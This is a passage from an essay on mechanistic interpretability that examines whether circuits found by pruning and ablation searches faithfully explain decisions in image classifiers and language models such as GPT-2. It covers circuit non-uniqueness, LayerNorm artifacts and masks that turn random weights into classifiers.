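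Zhang also tested whether class circuits show where pruning damages the model. Zhang scored each weight with Wanda, which multiplies the weight's magnitude by the strength of its input, then removed the 70% of weights with the lowest scores in each output row without retraining the model. Average accuracy on the 100 classes dropped to 70%.

For each class, Zhang then put some of the removed weights back and measured how much of the drop in the class's log-probability this reversed. A weight was eligible if the nodes at both of its ends belonged to the class's circuit. From these, Zhang drew a random sample of about three million weights on average, or 3.6% of the weights in the model's transformer blocks. There were three main controls:

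- weights from the circuits of other classes;
- weights between randomly chosen nodes;
- weights from outside the circuit, matched by layer and Wanda score.

Restoring weights from each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, summed over the classes, while no control undid more than 42%. A class's own circuit undid more damage than each control in at least 98 of the 100 classes, and average accuracy rose from 70% to 84%. When Zhang pruned by magnitude instead, restoring weights from the classes' own circuits undid 81% of the damage. In a second model, DeiT-B, it undid 80% of the damage from Wanda pruning, compared with at most 37% for the circuits of other classes.

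A stricter version of the test restored exactly the same number of weights inside and outside the circuit for each layer and range of scores. Restoring the inside weights undid 94% of the damage from pruning with Wanda, while restoring the outside weights undid 8%. The two groups had similar Wanda scores, so the scores didn't capture most of the difference between them.

Pruning lowered the log-probability of the American alligator class more than that of any other class. The alligator circuit contained 16.7% of the nodes before trimming. Pruning cut the model's accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%. Restoring this circuit also reversed 79% of the drop in log-probability, compared with 28% for other circuits.

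I think this is the best evidence so far that a learned set contains what a class depends on, because the test is very different from the one the search optimised. It doesn't prove that the set is sufficient, because the rest of the network still had the 30% of its weights that survived, or that the set is necessary, because Zhang restored weights to a damaged model instead of removing them from an intact one. The weights also aren't exclusive to their class, since restoring one class's circuit raised accuracy on images of other classes by 4.1 percentage points.

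### Learned sets against rankings

Wanda doesn't rank weights separately for each class, so it might be unfair to expect it to find the weights that matter for alligators. Zhang therefore tried five scores calculated for each class. For each score, Zhang restored the top-scoring removed weights, using the same number of weights as the circuit. The table shows how much of the damage this undid.

| Weights restored | After Wanda pruning | After magnitude pruning |
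|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the class's circuit | 95% | 82% |
| Top Wanda scores on images of the class | 65% | 55% |
| Top weight × gradient in the original model | 39% | 66% |
| The same, with other classes in the loss | 34% | 66% |
| Top predicted benefit in the pruned model | −40% | −235% |
| The same, with other classes in the loss | 21% | −154% |

The best ranking of individual weights undid 65% of Wanda's damage, while the circuit undid 95%. The circuit did better even though Zhang picked weights from it at random rather than choosing the best ones.

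The scores in the last two rows use the gradient in the pruned model to predict how much each weight would help if it were restored alone. These predictions can be badly wrong when many weights are restored together. When millions were restored, the share of other classes' images that the model assigned to the class rose by 60 to 88 percentage points. In a quarter of the classes after Wanda pruning, and in more after magnitude pruning, the class's own log-probability fell below its level in the pruned model, which is why some of the figures are negative.

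The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the search for a circuit used more data. Zhang computed the scores from 256 images of each class, plus 256 other images for some of the scores. The search made 45 passes through all of the class's training images and an equal number of other images. A ranking computed from more data might do better, although Edge Pruning's results suggest that extra data alone doesn't close the gap.

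Gao and colleagues also found that learning which nodes to keep gives much smaller circuits than keeping those with the highest gradient-based scores. This held at every level of task performance they tried, in small language models trained on Python code with most of their weights held at zero. They learned switches for single neurons and channels, and each edge in their circuits is a single weight. Ablating the learned circuits severely reduced the models' performance on the tasks.

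This search also took far more computation than a ranking, because the researchers ran it 256 times for each model and task to tune its settings. They aimed for good performance on the task rather than agreement with the full model. After choosing the nodes, they rescaled and shifted the circuit's logits to correct its confidence.

### Why matching accuracy is too weak a test

Two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images can disagree on up to 40% if they get different images wrong. A circuit or pruned network that keeps the original's accuracy may therefore classify many images differently.

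Hooker and colleagues reported in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) that pruning harms some classes much more than others, and later studies confirmed this. Hooker's team trained 30 models for each setting to separate real effects on a class from noise. The alligator class in Zhang's experiment is an extreme case. It lost 44 percentage points, far more than the average class.

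Developers usually retrain a network after pruning, which restores most of its accuracy but not all of its decisions. Zhang's measurements on DeiT-III show both:

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Same decision as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 100% |
| Lightly retrained, not pruned | 83.0% | 93.6% |
| Retrained, not pruned | 81.6% | 90.0% |
| 50% of weights removed, retrained | 81.6% | 90.4% |
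| 70% removed, retrained | 80.4% | 87.8% |
| 90% removed, retrained | 61.5% | 65.1% |

With 70% of its weights removed, the model lost 3.3 points of accuracy but changed its decision on 12.2% of images. Most of those changes seem to come from retraining rather than from the missing weights, because retraining without any pruning changed 10% of decisions. The light retraining, which lowered accuracy by less than one point, changed more than 6%. Training the pruned model to imitate the original, without using labels, still left 9.3% of decisions different. So if someone prunes and retrains a network, then uses the surviving connections to explain a decision, the original network may never have made that decision.

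Circuits that have not been retrained can also come close to the full model's accuracy but give different answers. Bhaskar and colleagues report that the CodeLlama circuit with 1,041 edges was only 2.75 points less accurate than the full model but gave a different answer in 10% of cases. The circuit with 1,464 edges differed from the model by 2 points in accuracy and gave a different answer in 8.75% of cases.

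Matching the network's decisions is a better test, but it doesn't measure how much probability the network gave them. Haider and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, using the John-and-Mary task, a choice between "he" and "she", and the task about the years of a war. The circuits weren't all the same size, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the methods, but it shows how different the results for accuracy and KL divergence can be.

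| Method | Names: KL | Names: accuracy | Pronouns: KL | Pronouns: accuracy | Years: KL | Years: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution ranking | 2.447 | 0% | 0.148 | 90.3% | 0.086 | 97.1% |
| Edge Pruning | 0.169 | 95.2% | 0.070 | 98.8% | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| DiscoGP | 6.687 | 93.1% | 5.090 | 95.2% | 2.812 | 61.5% |
| Haider and colleagues | 0.466 | 95.8% | 0.337 | 98.4% | 0.048 | 99.2% |

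Edge Pruning and DiscoGP differ by about two points of accuracy in choosing the right name. But a KL divergence of 6.687 means that, for the words GPT-2 gives high probability, the probabilities from DiscoGP's circuit are typically about 800 times too low, compared with about 1.2 times for Edge Pruning's. DiscoGP's circuit also gave the right name an average lead of 8.75 over the wrong one, more than twice the 3.62 in Edge Pruning's circuit. DiscoGP's circuit usually picks the right name of the two, but its margin and the other words it gives high probability have little to do with GPT-2's.

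## Whether there is only one such set

Each search in the last section produced one circuit for a task or class. Calling that circuit the reason for a decision requires the argument's third premise, that no very different set would have done as well. Gorban and colleagues remarked in 2020 that pruning a network to a minimal structure doesn't give a unique result. Experiments on language models have since shown how different the results can be.

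### Two circuits that share 4% of their edges

A simple way to test uniqueness is to repeat a search and penalise it for choosing the same edges again. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They ran DiscoGP with switches on edges only, set removed edges to zero, and added a term to the loss:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e in R} σ(l_e)

Here R is the set of edges that earlier searches chose, |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph, and σ(l_e) is roughly the probability that the new search will keep edge e. The new search can still reuse an edge in R, but doing so increases its loss.

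On the John-and-Mary task, this produced one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. On eight other tests of grammar and Python documentation, the overlap between two circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

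Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. But two random sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges would share about 46, and the two John-and-Mary circuits share about twice that many, even though the search was avoiding repeats.

The circuits are also less independent than the 4.1% suggests. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between two names. The second circuit can do the task alone, but the remaining network couldn't, even though it kept 1,193 of that circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the second circuit relies on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the other 30,000 or so edges interfere with it.

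### Twenty searches

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times with the overlap penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches that differed only in their random starting points shared 20 edges out of 6,560. The pattern was similar in another small language model, Pythia-160M, though its circuits were only about 80% accurate.

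These intersections are a strict test, because an edge is excluded if even one run omits it. Twenty random sets of about 929 edges would almost certainly have no edge in common, so even 11 shared edges suggests some common structure. Without the penalty, a pair of circuits from different starting points overlapped by 18.5%, compared with less than 2% for random sets. The search clearly selects some edges more often than chance would, but most of the edges it returns still depend on where it started.

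The circuits that other methods find also depend on arbitrary choices. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so they have no natural order. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visited these heads, its circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, of which only 302 appeared in every run.

Edge attribution involves no such order, but it found different circuits when the researchers changed the names in the prompts. These circuits overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges. This shows that the ranking is unstable, but it doesn't show that many good circuits exist, because these circuits performed poorly on the task.

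### Three edges that look indispensable

Very different circuits could still share a small core of edges that is enough to do the task. The 11 common edges look like such a core, since the model scored over 90% on the John-and-Mary task using only them. Chen and colleagues searched within them for the smallest set that still worked and found three edges, which form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head in the second-to-last layer, then to the output. With every other edge set to zero, the model picked the right name 86.7% of the time.

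The researchers then cut these edges in the otherwise intact model:

| Edges cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues are right that no single edge is indispensable, but cutting two lowers the model's accuracy to 31%. That is worse than guessing, so the damaged model usually scores the wrong name higher. This is odd because cutting any one edge already breaks the chain that worked in isolation. The damage from the second cut must therefore have another cause.

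Removing the three edges also lowered the larger circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded these edges found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But the task mixes two sentence patterns, which differ in the order of the names. Separate searches for each pattern found sparse circuits that worked well without any of the three edges. The three edges therefore seem necessary only for a single circuit that has to handle both patterns.

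### Why many circuits can exist

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting many circuits. Suppose four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the winner's lead. The first and last add 5 together, and so do the middle two, so two circuits with no edge in common have the same effect. The proof extends this idea to large networks:

1. Assume that each edge contributes a fixed amount to the outputs on each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is close to the sum of its edges' contributions.
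2. Divide the space of possible outputs into small boxes of width δ. If there are more possible circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall into the same box, and their contributions differ by at most δ.
3. If the winner's lead is more than twice the largest error in any output, both circuits make the same decision as the full network.
4. Only a limited number of circuits overlap heavily with any given one. If a box contains more than that number, some pair in it must have little overlap.

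With E edges in the graph and s edges in each circuit, the second step requires

C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where C(E, s) is the number of possible circuits, B is the largest contribution an edge can make, and D is the number of outputs multiplied by the number of prompts.

The number of possible 929-edge circuits in GPT-2 small's graph has about 1,800 digits, but the number of boxes grows with every prompt. If we record only the winner's lead and divide its range into 100 intervals, 1,000 prompts give 100^1000 boxes, a number with 2,001 digits. There are then more boxes than circuits, so the counting argument no longer guarantees a match.

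The proof's other assumptions are demanding too. Interactions between parts undermine its first step, and it leaves out LayerNorm. It also assumes that a circuit's logits stay close to the full network's, which is doubtful when 97% of the edges carry zero. The proof explains well how different circuits could make the same decisions, but the evidence that they do in GPT-2 comes from the experiments.

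### Tiny networks and single decisions

In a small enough network, researchers can list every circuit instead of searching for one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. Many of its circuits reproduced XOR without error, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations.

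They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for each in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these involve different intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, each in more than one place, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

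Those experiments, like those of Chen and colleagues, concern behaviour over a whole set of inputs. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied single decisions in three language models with one to two billion weights. Each question needed two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to the correct one. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

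Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that changed the answer had one to eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Someone who found only one of these subsets could easily have mistaken it for the part of the model that controlled the answer.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer's logit led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. It is consistent with Chen and colleagues' proof, though. A large lead lets more circuits reproduce a decision, because they can be less exact, but it leaves fewer small groups of neurons that can overturn it.

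### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Two circuits with different edges might still be parts of one mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task. The model reads a list of unrelated words that ends by repeating its first five, and it must then give the word that followed them the first time. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times in each condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

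The circuits varied a great deal, even within one band. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. But a circuit did about as well on test data from another run in the same band as on test data from its own run.

Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions used each edge. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. The edges found in all five conditions included most of a known copying mechanism, in which some heads track the preceding word and others find an earlier match and copy what followed it.

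The figure of 11 shared edges out of 7,382 may therefore greatly understate how much Chen and colleagues' circuits overlap. It counts only the edges that appear in every run, and the circuits may have a larger core that appears in most runs.

The edges that appeared in only one condition weren't specialised for that condition either. When Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy on the other conditions rose 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the condition the added edges came from.

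To check that their tests could detect two mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or look up an answer in a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that the models used different parts for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by an average of 79%, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

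Makou and colleagues argue convincingly that repeated runs of one search can return different pieces of the same mechanism. But they didn't test circuits that a penalty had forced to differ, and the average overlap between their circuits was never below 37%. Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that two circuits compute the answer in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that most of their results can't show whether a model has several redundant mechanisms or the search picks different subsets of one. They suggest that ablating several circuits together would help settle this.

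Different circuits probably do reflect different mechanisms in some cases. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares circuits for variants of the same task. The two circuits worked on each other's variants in only 43 of 136 pairs. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the copying circuits by overlap alone, so they need to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

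### Asking more of a circuit

Chen and colleagues' two circuits had to rank one name above another, but they didn't have to match GPT-2's probabilities for those names or for any other word. There are presumably many more ways to do the first than the second. The researchers tested this with Edge Pruning, running the search from different random starting points with two different goals:

| Task | Goal of the search | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average edges | Accuracy |
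|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | Give the right answer | 6% | 320 | 98.7% |
| John and Mary | Match all the model's probabilities | 34% | 499 | 97.0% |
| Python documentation | Give the right answer | 11% | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Python documentation | Match all the model's probabilities | 34% | 3,428 | 88.3% |

Chen and colleagues regard the higher agreement as misleading, because matching every probability makes the search keep edges that have nothing to do with the task. That objection is fair if we want to know how a model *could* choose between two names. But the stricter goal seems better for explaining why the model made its own decision, since a circuit that produces the right name by the wrong mechanism doesn't explain that decision. Part of the apparent non-uniqueness therefore comes from using too loose a goal. Even so, an overlap of 34% is far from uniqueness, since two circuits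 of equal size with that overlap share only about half of their edges.

Circuits also agree more when they are described in larger pieces, such as nodes rather than edges. The two John-and-Mary circuits that share 4.1% of their edges overlap in 64% of their nodes. However, each circuit includes about 70% of all the nodes, so two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%.

Finding that circuits share large parts may also reveal little about a particular task. Li and Subramani found that ablating one task's circuit of heads and MLPs hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit, because the circuits contained mostly the same MLPs. Makou and colleagues found that a list of parts is easy to overrate. When they kept every edge leaving the nodes in their shared core, instead of only the edges ACDC had chosen, accuracy rose by 22 to 85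 percentage points, depending on the model.

We can ask whether an explanation is unique only after choosing how much detail it should contain. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point formally. Under its definition, any circuit has several interpretations at different levels of abstraction, and the circuit itself counts as one of them, though not a useful one.

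### Whether one of several explanations can be true

An explanation doesn't have to be unique to be true. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view on which a good explanation only needs to let people predict or control the network's behaviour. Several circuits could do this. They also discuss explanatory pluralism, the view that different explanations of the same thing can coexist. Pluralists usually mean explanations used to answer different questions or based on different simplifications, whereas the rival circuits in the XOR network are used to answer the same question and simplify the network in the same way.

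Suppose a committee of nine needs five votes to pass a motion, and seven members vote in favour. There are 21 ways to choose five of those seven, and any one of these groups had enough votes to pass the motion. It would be wrong to call one group *the* reason the motion passed, because the other two supporters contributed just as much. The better explanation is that seven members voted in favour and only five votes were needed.

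A circuit may be like one of these groups. If connections outside it also supported the decision, singling it out is arbitrary, and a fuller explanation would describe the combined effect of the circuit and those connections. But an explanation can leave out spare connections that would have contributed only after a failure. Chen and colleagues say that their alternative circuits are active in normal operation, but they tested each circuit with all other edges set to zero. This test shows that a circuit can do the task, but not that it contributed to the intact model's decision.

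### What can be proved

We might try to restore uniqueness by accepting only circuits with nothing to spare. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards for this. Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six. The two equal pairs cancel, so the output is always x₂. The table gives a circuit that meets each standard.

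| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single part breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal, or irreducible | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal, or smallest | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

A network can have more than one irreducible circuit. This network has five, and the one made of v₂ and v₄ shares nothing with the one made of v₁. The smallest circuit is unique here, but in the earlier example where either of two connections is enough, each connection on its own is a smallest circuit.

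Finding the smallest circuit by checking every subset quickly becomes impossible as networks grow. A network with 72 parts has almost five billion trillion subsets. Hadad and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham of the computational complexity of circuit discovery, and note that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute. Circuits that meet weaker standards take fewer checks to find. A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of checks that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. Finding a locally minimal circuit takes repeated passes through the parts, and the number of checks can grow with the square of the network's size.

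One pass is enough to find an irreducible circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Ordinary tests don't guarantee this. In the earlier network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, the third unit alone matches the full network, but adding the first unit breaks the match. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding parts never breaks a working circuit if the test requires the circuit to stay close to the full network's output for every input and every replacement value in given ranges.

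The researchers use the same condition to look for the smallest circuit. They define a blocking set as a group of parts from which every working circuit must include at least one. The smallest collection that includes a part from every blocking set is a smallest circuit. Finding this collection is a hard problem, but existing programs often solve it quickly. Even if the researchers list only some of the blocking sets, they get a lower limit on the circuit's size. In tests on handwritten digits, a one-pass search sometimes found a circuit of this size, which proved that no working circuit could be smaller.

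Hadad and colleagues joined the network and the circuit into one larger network, then used a verification program to prove that their outputs stay close across a whole range of inputs. They compared this method with an ordinary search that checks only sample images, using zero ablation for both. "Robust" means that the circuit's output stayed close to the network's for every small change to those images.

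| Task | Parts in the network | Sampled search: average size | Sampled search: robust | Provable search: average size | Provable search: robust | Provable search: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 17 minutes |
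| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 50 minutes |

The sampled searches took less than a second, but most of their circuits stopped matching the network on some inputs very close to the images used to find them. Requiring proof that the circuit matches on those nearby inputs fixes this and adds only a few parts. The circuit still isn't unique, because it depends on the order in which the search tests the parts. The method is also far from working on language models. The largest network in these tests had 72 parts, while GPT-2 small's graph has about 32,500 edges.

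## Whether selected connections do the same work in the whole network

The argument's fourth premise is that the selected connections do the same work in the whole network as when everything else is ablated. That premise fails if a search can build a mechanism that the network never used. DiscoGP's circuits in untrained speech models suggested that this can happen, and earlier experiments on images show how much a search can build.

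### Masks that turn random weights into a classifier

An untrained network with random weights recognises about 10% of handwritten digits, the same as guessing. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, set some of these random weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. To choose which weights to keep, they trained a copy of the network and picked the ones that ended up large. Accuracy rose to nearly 40%, and to about 80% when they kept only the large weights whose sign had not changed during training.

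They then learned the mask by gradient descent, much as DiscoGP does, and reached 95.3% on digits and 65.4% on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Replacing each weight with a constant of the same sign and scaling up the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones raised the best results to 98.0% and 76.5%. Ordinary training of the same two networks gave 97.7% and 78.3%.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that masking is a kind of training. Pruning the weights that are smallest after training tends to remove those that training was moving towards zero, so setting them to zero moves the network in the direction that training would have taken it.

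Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. They gave every random weight a score, used only the top-scoring weights in each layer, and repeatedly adjusted the scores:

s ← s − α × w × a × ∂L/∂z

Here w is the weight, a is the sending unit's activation, z is the receiving unit's weighted sum, L is the loss, and α sets the step size. Because a × ∂L/∂z is the gradient with respect to the weight, each step subtracts a multiple of weight times gradient. Researchers use the same product to rank connections in trained networks. Here, summing it over many steps selects a good classifier from untrained weights.

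A large network called Wide ResNet-50 reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet with 30% of its random weights. A trained ResNet-34 with slightly more weights than that subset matched this accuracy, while a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1%.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of performing well, and there are S subnetworks, the probability that none performs well is roughly (1 − q)^S. Forty weights have about 1.1 trillion subsets, so if each had a one-in-a-billion chance of performing well, about a thousand would be expected to. This is only an intuition, since subnetworks overlap and their chances aren't independent. But it fits the finding that accuracy was highest when the mask kept 30% to 70% of the weights, where there are the most possible subsets. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes later theoretical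 work suggesting that pruning a random network can match training its weights, provided the pruning method is good enough.

These masks kept millions of weights and were chosen to produce correct labels. A search for a small circuit that reproduces a trained network's own output is more constrained, so it might seem less likely to find a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

### Circuits that wake inactive neurons

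A small example shows that a search can go wrong even with the network's own output as its target. Suppose a network has two hidden units:

- P = ReLU(x)
- Q = ReLU(x − P)
- output = P + Q

When x is 1, P is 1, Q is 0 and the output is 1. If we remove P, it no longer suppresses Q, so Q rises to 1 and the output is still 1. A circuit that contains only Q therefore matches the full network on every input, although Q is never active in the full network.

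Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found the same thing in VGG-16, an image classifier. They looked for the smallest group of neurons that preserved the network's response to a single image. To show what this goal permits, they wrote an algorithm that repeatedly removed the active neurons that seemed to matter least but deliberately never removed an inactive one. As neurons disappeared, some inactive ones switched on and took over. The final circuits each contained a tenth of the network's neurons. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, about 69% of the neurons in these circuits had been inactive in the original network.

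An algorithm designed to select inactive neurons shows only that such a failure is possible. A further test therefore used an earlier method, which gives each neuron an adjustable gate and wasn't designed to find inactive neurons. When all the gates started fully open, about 8% of the neurons it selected had originally been inactive. When the gates started at random values, the circuits matched the originally active neurons less closely.

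The researchers also generated images that would strongly activate the output while only the selected neurons were working. For a photograph of figs, most circuits found by pruning produced something like noise. Circuits of neurons chosen by their contribution to the original response produced recognisable figs. One of their measures of contribution was

|a × ∂F/∂a|

where a is a neuron's activation and F is the output. An inactive neuron scores zero, so this ranking can't select one.

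This solves one problem but brings back an earlier one, because a ranking by contribution leaves out inactive neurons that affect the decision. In the toy network that tells sevens from ones, it omits hidden unit B, although "seven" won partly because B stayed inactive. An explanation can therefore include an inactive neuron, as long as the neuron is identified as inactive. The circuits that Khakzar and colleagues criticise work only because such neurons become active in them.

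### Thirty nodes for a nonsense task

In February 2026, Jacob Drori looked for similar problems in the small language models that Gao and colleagues had introduced, in which training holds most weights at zero. Drori trained such models on simple stories and learned which nodes to keep for three tasks. He mostly reproduced the earlier work's main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones at the same loss, though on a task about question marks only two of the sparse models did.

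One task was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". Drori replaced it with a nonsense version, in which the right continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A well-trained model would not continue the phrase this way, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means a probability of about 95% for the required word. On the real task, about 10 nodes were enough for a similar loss.

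The real task needed fewer nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But finding a 30-node circuit that performs a task almost perfectly is not enough to show that the model performs the task that way, or at all.

Drori then compared the circuits with the full models. In one circuit for the real pronoun task, all the attention nodes belonged to a single head. In the full model, this head reads mainly from the name when the model is about to predict the pronoun. The circuit lacked the parts that make the head focus on the name, so its head read equally from every position. The circuit still worked because the nodes that carry information through the head responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

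Some nodes also played different roles in the circuit than in the full model. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit, so it couldn't have been helping the full model choose a question mark.

The last check used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him", meaning Leo. In every prompt used for the search, the two names had opposite genders, so the model could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

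Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. On the same prompts, many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, as the second rule would.

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not that training models with sparse weights is a mistake. Nobody yet knows whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits than ordinary ones if the search returned only faithful circuits. The evidence comes from small models and a few simple tasks, but the gender test still shows that circuits with a low loss can follow a different rule from the model they came from.

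### LayerNorm amplifies what remains

LayerNorm can make a circuit misleading. Its rescaling partly makes up for the loss of a single attention head, and this rescaling can have a much larger effect in a circuit search, which removes nearly everything.

Suppose ten components each add 0.3 to the stream in the direction that favours "Mary", for a total of 3, while other components add 4 in a perpendicular direction. If we simplify LayerNorm to division by the stream's length, which is 5, the signal for "Mary" becomes 0.6. If we keep only one of the ten components and set everything else to zero, the stream's length is 0.3, so the signal becomes 1. This one-component circuit contains a tenth of the original signal but favours "Mary" more strongly than the full network does.

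The obvious remedy is to freeze the scale, dividing by 5 in both cases. The lone component's signal is then 0.06, and the search has to keep the other nine to match the network. Drori found that freezing the scales led to much larger circuits at the same loss. The circuits also did better on names of the same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. Drori tuned the search once for each model and used the same settings for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice of settings may account for the difference.

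Zhang tested the same remedy on image classifiers, with circuits that had learned from labels. Freezing LayerNorm's scales lowered the circuits' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points in the original DeiT-III, but by only 11.3 points in a version with 90% of its weights removed. Letting LayerNorm rescale freely therefore inflates the accuracy of some models' circuits more than others'.

Freezing the scales during the search caused a different problem, because ablation can also enlarge the stream, and dividing a large stream by a small original scale produces very large values. If the original scale is 0.5 and the ablated stream has a length of 5, the result has a length of 10 instead of 1. Nine of Zhang's circuits lost all their nodes.

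Zhang solved this by dividing by the larger of the original and current scales, a clamp that prevents amplification. The clamp also affects the conclusions. With it, circuits in a model with 70% of its weights removed were 0.77 percentage points larger than in the original model. Without it, they were 0.18 points smaller, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

A clamped circuit can't run by itself, however, because it needs the full model's scales. When Zhang evaluated the clamped circuits without the clamp, their average fidelity, measured by Cohen's kappa, fell from 0.78 to 0.63. This dependence is a drawback if we want a small network that works on its own, but it matters less for explaining a decision, because the full model's scales were part of the computation that produced the decision.

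### Removed parts whose errors cancel

A circuit can also reproduce the right output because the errors from removing the rest of the network happen to cancel. Suppose four parts of a network contribute 1, 5, −3 and −2 to the winner's lead, which is therefore 1. A circuit that contains only the first part also produces a lead of 1, so it looks perfect, although each of the other three parts has a larger effect on the lead. A search that rewards small circuits is likely to find circuits like this, because removing parts whose contributions cancel makes the circuit smaller without changing the lead.

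Removing some of the parts outside the circuit can reveal the problem, but removing all of them at once can't. Of the eight ways to keep or remove the other three parts, five leave the lead positive and three make it negative. For example, removing 5 while keeping −3 and −2 lowers the lead to −4.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, define a set of parts as mechanistically faithful if every larger set that includes it is also sufficient. This means we should be able to remove the remaining parts in any combination, or turn them down partway, without changing the output much. They use the definition to train a method that divides a network's weights into new parts.

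Testing every combination is impossible in a large network, so earlier versions of Bushnaq and colleagues' method tried random ones. But random combinations can miss the worst cases. If ten of the other parts contribute 1 each and ten contribute −1 each, a random combination will usually be roughly balanced. The chance of keeping all the negative parts and none of the positive ones is about one in a million. The researchers therefore use an adversary, a second search for the combination that does the most damage.

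*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* traced how a language model reached particular outputs, and the adversary seemed important for identifying which parts had mattered. The paper's announcement says this casts doubt on the circuits found by most other methods, which use random ablations or remove as much as possible. The evidence comes from one model with 67 million weights, but the argument from cancellation applies to any network.

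An adversary with complete freedom could exploit random noise on a particular input to break a circuit that describes the network correctly. One way to limit the adversary is to make it choose a single combination for a whole batch of inputs.

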